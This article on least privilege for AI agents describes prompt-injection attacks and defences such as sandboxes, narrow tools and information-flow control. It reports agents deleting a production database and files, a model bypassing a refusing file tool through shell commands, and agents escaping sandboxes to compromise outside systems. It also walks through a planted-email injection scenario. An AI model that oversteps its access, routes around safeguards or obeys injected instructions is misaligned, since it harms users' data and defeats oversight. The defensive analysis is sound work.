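The best-known case happened at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. In April 2026, its founder reported that an agent had deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it had a problem with a credential, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held real customer data at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

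TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway's system accepted the deletion in a single call, without confirmation, and kept the backups on the same volume as the data. The access token also worked across environments. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent had found this token, and the company had not realised how much the token allowed.

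The excess permission probably mattered most. A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the deletion whatever the model tried. A confirmation step would have helped only if a person had to answer it, since an agent trying to fix a problem could confirm its own request. Separate backups would have made recovery much easier, though they would not have prevented the deletion. The Verge says the data was eventually recovered, and ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token* says Railway has since changed its system to prevent a repeat.

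In another case, from September 2026, a coding agent deleted 48,000 files after mishandling Windows junctions (SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*). A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to one stored elsewhere, so a program that empties it may delete files in a place the user never mentioned. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* names the agent as Claude Code but calls the deletion alleged.

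If the account is accurate, an approval prompt might not have helped much, because a request to delete one folder can look harmless when the folder is really a link. The user also had less than two minutes to notice and intervene. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the project should have protected files outside it, since the operating system checks a file's actual location.

### Why nobody knows the rate

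Researchers can't estimate how often agents cause harm from the public counts alone, because these include only failures, not how many agents ran or for how long. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, for example, lists 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. That number would be alarming if it came from thousands of tasks, but reassuring if it came from billions.

Cyera sells data-security software, and many of the other figures also come from security companies, including HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks. Their technical findings can still be sound, and vendors of the affected software have confirmed several by issuing fixes. But security companies choose which cases to publish, and alarming cases help them sell their products. University researchers have less incentive to select alarming cases, but their tests mostly measure weaknesses rather than losses.

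Accidents are probably easier to count than thefts. When an agent deletes a project, the owner usually notices within minutes and may complain online. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that recorded this. The cases users never noticed typically involved stolen credentials, and they are in the data only because security researchers reported them. Companies may miss attacks too. In Eykholt and colleagues' tests, the existing monitoring raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. The small number of prompt injections among the 290 reports is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

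Even when a company notices, it has little reason to tell anyone. PocketOS is one of the few well-documented cases, largely because its founder wrote about it.

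## What does least privilege look like in a working agent?

A developer can work out what a manipulated or mistaken agent could access, even without knowing how often agents cause harm. Least privilege reduces that access, which is easiest to see in a single job.

Elena rents out two flats. Every morning, an AI assistant reads her new mail and drafts replies to tenants, builders and people looking for somewhere to live. One message looks like an ordinary enquiry about a flat, but it contains instructions for the assistant to collect the tenants' documents and send them to an outside address. In this example, the model is fooled and tries to obey.

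### One message, two designs

In the first design, the assistant has a general command tool, access to the whole disk and a permanent token for Elena's mail account. It needs no approval for anything.

The model reads the message and returns a tool call to search the disk. The framework runs the call and finds tenancy agreements, bank details and scanned passports. A second call sends them to the stranger. The assistant then drafts the morning's replies as usual, so Elena may notice nothing. If the assistant also sent the mail token, the stranger could read her mail from another computer until she revoked the token.

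The second design does the same job with five limits:

- The assistant can read the inbox but can't change or delete anything in it.
- Its only other tool saves a draft reply. It has no tool for sending.
- It runs in a sandbox with an empty working folder and can connect only to the mail service and the model provider.
- Its mail token expires after an hour, and a credential broker keeps the token hidden from it.
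- Elena approves each reply by pressing "send" in her own mail program, which the assistant can't operate.

The same trick works on the model, but it has no tool that can search the disk. At worst, it can read other messages in the inbox and copy a tenant's details into its draft reply to the stranger.

| What the message could reach | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Files on Elena's computer | Everything she can open | Nothing outside the empty folder |
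| Elena's mail | Every folder, with power to delete | The inbox, read-only |
| Sending mail in her name | Immediately | Only if she sends the draft |
| Other websites | Any | None |
| The mail token | Can be copied and used until revoked | Hidden, and expires within an hour |
| The assistant's own instructions | Can be rewritten | Out of reach |

Drafts are still a weakness, because approval fatigue affects them as well as commands, and Elena could send twenty replies without reading them. The framework could limit the harm by starting a new session for each conversation and giving the assistant access only to that conversation. A reply to the stranger then couldn't contain another tenant's details, because the model would never have received them.

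Some mail services grant drafting and sending as a single permission, so the token in the second design may be able to send mail. The broker then has to refuse requests to send.

### Narrow tools instead of a command tool

The drafting tool needs only the message to answer and the text of the reply as inputs. The framework can take the recipient's address from the original message, so the model can't choose a different one. Checking this takes a few lines of ordinary code.

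A narrow tool can also control where information comes from. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes an agent that compiles bibliographies and must use only records from a trusted database. If the agent has one tool for fetching records and another for writing any text to a file, it can write a record it has made up. A single tool that fetches a record and writes it to the file prevents this. But the agent can no longer use code to sort or filter the records, so the model has to look through them one by one.

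The drafting tool doesn't accept commands, so it has no command text to misread. The alternative is to keep a general command tool and check the text of each command, which is easy to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite a fault reported in Claude Code in March 2026, in which it checked only the first of several joined commands against its list of forbidden ones.

Zhou and colleagues built a system called ELBA to keep some of the flexibility. Its agent writes short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type can record which outside actions it may take. ELBA checks each program before running it and rejects any that could take a forbidden action. The bibliography agent can sort and filter freely, but only records that came from the database can go into the file. Elena's assistant could similarly use code to sort her inbox by urgency without gaining access to her disk.

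### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections

Narrow tools can have bugs, and an agent that also has a command tool can often bypass their restrictions. When Li and colleagues gave a real model a file-writing task in Gemini CLI, it wrote outside the workspace through a command in all five runs. In four of them, it first tried the file tool, which refused. No attacker was involved, and the model used the command to finish its task. A sandbox around the whole process could have blocked these writes.

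Outgoing connections also need a limit that covers every tool. None of the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested would block a command from reaching an internal machine. In tests with a real model, Codex CLI connected to the machine in all five runs and Gemini CLI in one, while Claude Code never tried. All three used the same model, so the difference probably came from their system prompts and tools.

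Agents restricted to a short list of permitted destinations can still reach others through them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were in internal training and evaluation runs, with some of the model's safeguards turned off. Their sandboxes restricted direct connections but let them use a shared service for downloading software packages. That service could make internet requests on their behalf, and agents in separate sandboxes could use its storage to communicate. The agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them.

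The paper attributes this incident to an incomplete sandbox rather than to a general inability of sandboxes to hold a sufficiently capable agent. Its argument is that an agent can effectively do anything a permitted service can do for it. This explains the failure well, but it also means that an operator has to examine every service the agent can reach, and large general-purpose services are hard to examine.

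Elena's mail service poses the same problem on a smaller scale. It exists to send information to other people, so an allowlist of websites can't stop a leak through it. The agent has no tool for sending mail, which prevents such a leak.

### Access for one task

Elena wants the assistant to attach a boiler certificate to a reply. She could give it permanent access to her documents, but the next misleading message could then lead the assistant to misuse that access. The framework could instead show her a file picker and give the assistant only the file she chooses. Many phone apps receive photos this way. Elena has to identify the certificate anyway, so granting permission takes no extra work.

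Permissions are harder to derive from a request such as "sort out the boiler complaint". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this an open research problem. Formal rules need exact terms, but people use words like "sensitive", whose meaning depends on the situation. If a model writes the rules, nobody can yet guarantee that they match what the user meant.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests how much this matters. Its system, CoDA, fixes a policy before the agent reads any outside text, then prevents the model from producing a tool call that would break the policy. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes as combining ordinary tasks with planted instructions in more than 900 ways. The tasks cover office work (including email), banking, travel and workplace chat on Slack. AgentDojo determines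 whether an attack worked by checking the final state of the simulated accounts, such as whether an email was sent.

With ideal policies, none of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded. The agent completed somewhat fewer tasks in three of the four areas and somewhat more in travel. But when a model selected the policies and the attacker could keep adjusting the attack, about 10% of the banking scenarios ended in a breach, while none did in the other three areas. Even if CoDA enforces a policy perfectly, a policy that is too broad can still allow harm.

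More specific requests also seem to help. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks tailored to the agent under test, sorted banking tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, 66.7% of attacks succeeded when the user left the action open, but 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. "Draft a reply to each enquiry" is therefore probably a safer request than "deal with my mail", whatever tools the assistant has.

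### What sub-agents inherit

When an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, it could give the sub-agent less access than it has itself, but Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI don't. Li and colleagues tested each in three permission modes, and in all 45 runs the sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could.

In ELBA, a parent agent can give a sub-agent stricter limits than its own, but not looser ones. If Elena's assistant used a sub-agent only to read attachments, the assistant could let it return text but block it from searching the disk, saving a draft or contacting a website.

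The parent agent also needs a way to identify who wrote the text it gets back. In Li and colleagues' tests, Codex CLI put a plain-text sender label above each sub-agent's report, and a report could contain a false label that looked identical to a real one. Claude Code and Gemini CLI changed the report's format so that a false label stood out. Li and colleagues did not test whether a false label changed what the parent did.

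### Keeping a stranger's text from authorising an action

Suppose Elena gets tired of pressing "send" and wants the assistant to send some replies itself. If she gives it permission to send mail, that permission applies whether a request came from her or from a stranger's message. Niu and colleagues identify a similar weakness in OpenClaw and related agents, which use one shared set of credentials for outgoing calls regardless of where a request came from.

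Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data with its source and checking the labels before an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds a failure to control information flow in all eleven of the real attacks it reviews, and excess privilege in at least six. For Elena's mail, the rules could work like this:

1. Elena asks for replies to her new messages. The framework labels her request as trusted.
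2. A sub-agent opens the stranger's message. The framework now labels everything the sub-agent produces as influenced by that stranger.
3. The sub-agent asks to search Elena's other mail. The framework sees the label and refuses, because a stranger has no right to search her mail.
4. The sub-agent writes a reply. The framework passes it to the main agent as a sealed item, which the main agent can save as a draft but can't read.
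5. The main agent moves on to the next message. The stranger's text has never entered its input, so it can't affect the other replies.

This lets code enforce the rule, passed on by David C, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Zhou and colleagues based ELBA's policies for AgentDojo on the same principle.

They then tested those policies on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. All four models resisted all 105 standard attacks without any policy, so the researchers simulated a completely fooled model. Whenever a sub-agent received a planted instruction, they removed its real task and left only the attacker's text. Each figure in the table is out of 735 runs.

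| Model | Attacks resisted without policy | Attacks resisted with policy | Tasks completed without policy | Tasks completed with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The policies stopped every attack. AgentDojo had scored 29 attacks across all the runs as successful, but the researchers checked them by hand and found that they had failed. With the policies in place, the agents completed between 33% and 44% fewer tasks. The perfect score means that no action broke the policy, but the policy may not cover every harm a user might care about.

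The lost tasks are lost because the rules block helpful requests along with harmful ones. If a tenant writes to ask when the boiler inspection is, the sub-agent needs to check Elena's calendar after reading the message. The rules block this for the same reason they block the stranger's search.

Labels also spread. When a model reads ten messages together, nobody can reliably tell which of them shaped a particular sentence, so the framework has to give the model's output all ten labels. After a busy morning, almost everything may count as untrusted. Keeping each message in a separate sub-agent, as in the steps above, slows the spread.

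Other systems have lost less utility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which tracks labels as the agent works and can hide selected information from the model. FIDES performed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely with what the paper calls a "modest loss in utility". This result isn't directly comparable with the previous one because the systems used different models and rules.

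### Which defences count as a reference monitor?

Li and colleagues assessed common types of defence against Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor. This table gives some of their ratings:

| Defence | Can't be bypassed | Can't be tampered with | Can be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Marking outside text as data | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Partly | No | No |
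| Code that intercepts tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information-flow rules | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy enforced by code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox around the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A sentence in Elena's system prompt saying "never send documents to strangers" fails all three criteria. The model may ignore it, a stranger can argue against it in a message that enters the same input, and nobody can prove in advance what the model will do. Li and colleagues write that every defence placed in the model's input fails all three, although their ratings give the trained defences partial credit for being hard to bypass.

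The "yes" ratings hold only for the paths that a check covers. If Elena's first assistant were given a secure drafting tool but kept its command tool and mail token, it could still send mail by running a command.

These ratings come mostly from analysing each defence's design, and a product can implement a good design badly. A flawless sandbox can keep Elena's assistant away from her disk, but it can't detect which of two permitted drafts contains a tenant's bank details.

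### Why not rely on a better model?

The best argument against least-privilege controls is that modern models already resist most prompt injections. Zhou and colleagues' four models resisted the standard attacks without added defenses, and Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all attacks in tests the company commissioned. For many people, choosing a stronger model may prevent more harm than a sandbox they never configure.

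But those results depend on the attacks used. In *AutoDojo*'s tests of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, fewer than 10% of the standard attacks worked, and an injection-detection filter reduced this to zero. When the benchmark tailored its attacks to get past the filter, 8.2% succeeded, a higher rate than the standard attacks had without the filter.

An attacker can also try many times. Suppose a model fails once in a thousand attempts and each attempt is independent. (The numbers are invented.) The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is:

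1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

At a 0.1% success rate, an attacker who sends one message to each of 50,000 assistants would expect to fool about 50 of them. Real attempts aren't independent, because a message that fails once will often fail again, and one that works may work against many people using the same model. But even a low success rate gives the attacker a reason to keep trying.

An enforced limit doesn't depend on how persuasive a message is. If the assistant has no way to open Elena's passport scans, no message can persuade it to open them. The limit can still fail because of a bug or a badly chosen rule, but a developer can find and fix these, and the fix applies to every message. By contrast, a developer who retrains a model after an attack can't be sure that a slightly different message won't work.

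Better models are still useful when an agent's permissions are limited. Elena's second assistant could still draft a reply that quotes the wrong rent or promises a stranger a viewing on a day she is away. A model that understands the correspondence might catch these mistakes, which no permission rule would.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives an email assistant that can write to any inbox as one example of excessive permission. The document is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May 2026.

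The agencies recommend most of the limits in Elena's second design. They want each agent to have only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task is complete. They also want isolation between agents, human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

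The guidance advises developers and vendors to build in fail-safe defaults that contain unexpected behaviour. It also advises vendors and operators to configure agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. Operators therefore share responsibility for safe defaults, but a developer can't meet the guidance by shipping permissive settings and leaving operators to find the safe ones. OpenClaw's default of running commands without approval is hard to reconcile with this.

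The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses, which usually have security staff. Elena is technically an operator too, but she has probably never heard the term. If she installs an assistant and changes nothing, her security depends on the developer's default settings.

Some of the recommendations are much weaker than others. Alongside least privilege and isolation, the agencies suggest ranking instructions in the prompt, filtering for injections and using a second agent to check tasks. They advise overlapping layers, so none of these has to work alone. But they don't distinguish measures that can enforce a limit from those that only make a mistake less likely, and an organisation with little time could easily pick the weaker ones.

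OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published one for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, connect most of its ten entries to real incidents. Several of the entries fit Elena's first assistant:

- **Agent goal hijack:** the stranger's message redirects the assistant.
- **Tool misuse:** the assistant uses a legitimate tool to send documents to the wrong person.
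- **Identity and privilege abuse:** the assistant acts with all of Elena's authority.
- **Memory and context poisoning:** the message changes notes that later sessions will read.
- **Human-agent trust exploitation:** a convincing explanation leads Elena to approve something harmful.

According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the OWASP framework adds a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. This goes slightly further than least privilege. For example, Elena's assistant might have permission to read the inbox but still have to wait for her to start it each morning. The recommended measures include strict input checks, least privilege and human oversight.

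OWASP organises its list by type of failure and addresses it to both builders and defenders, so it is useful for finding risks but less useful for deciding who should have prevented one. The agencies' division by role makes it clearer who is responsible for defaults.

Companies also use the OWASP name loosely. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) presents OpenClaw as vulnerable to every item on the OWASP list, but the article's ten headings differ from the official ones, and its entry on communication between agents describes only a risk for possible future versions.

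### Do tight limits make an agent useless?

Elena's first assistant could find a lost warranty, fix her printer and compare insurance quotes, while her second can only draft replies. People who install a general assistant usually want the first kind, and a developer can't write a narrow tool for every job users will think of.

The conflict is sharper for some parts of an agent than for others. Kim and colleagues describe seven ways an agent can be more or less flexible, and more flexibility generally means more risk. Elena's mail assistant needs a lot of flexibility in two of them, because it has to read messages from anyone and her mail is private. It needs little in the other five, since it can follow a fixed sequence of steps, take only one kind of action, use a few known tools, remember almost nothing and work entirely in text. As long as she only wants replies, she loses very little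 by restricting those five.

The measured loss in task completion also varies widely between designs. With its policies on, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL, an earlier system that plans its actions before reading any outside data. Weaker defences can also reduce task completion. The injection filter in *AutoDojo* cut the share of ordinary tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and tailored attacks still got through. Some of the loss therefore comes from the particular defence rather than from security in general, and better designs may reduce it.

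A blocked action doesn't have to end the task either. When the rules stop the assistant from checking the calendar for a tenant, the framework can ask Elena, who knows the tenant and can answer in a second. Zhou and colleagues note that strict rules can safely reduce the number of approval requests, because actions that clearly satisfy the rules don't need one. Benchmarks that count every blocked task as a failure don't account for tasks that could continue with Elena's approval, though she would still have to read the remaining requests.

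The six agencies are stricter and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would rule out even a carefully built assistant for a mailbox that contains tenants' bank details. Many people will use one anyway, so it is still worth designing the assistant to limit the damage it can do.

Elena could also use two agents. The narrow one reads her mail every morning without supervision. The other has the command tool and fixes the printer, but it cannot read her mail, and she runs it only while she is at the computer. A stranger could then no longer reach her whole disk just by sending her an email. However, she can no longer ask one assistant for everything, and the printer agent could still pick up bad instructions from a web page.
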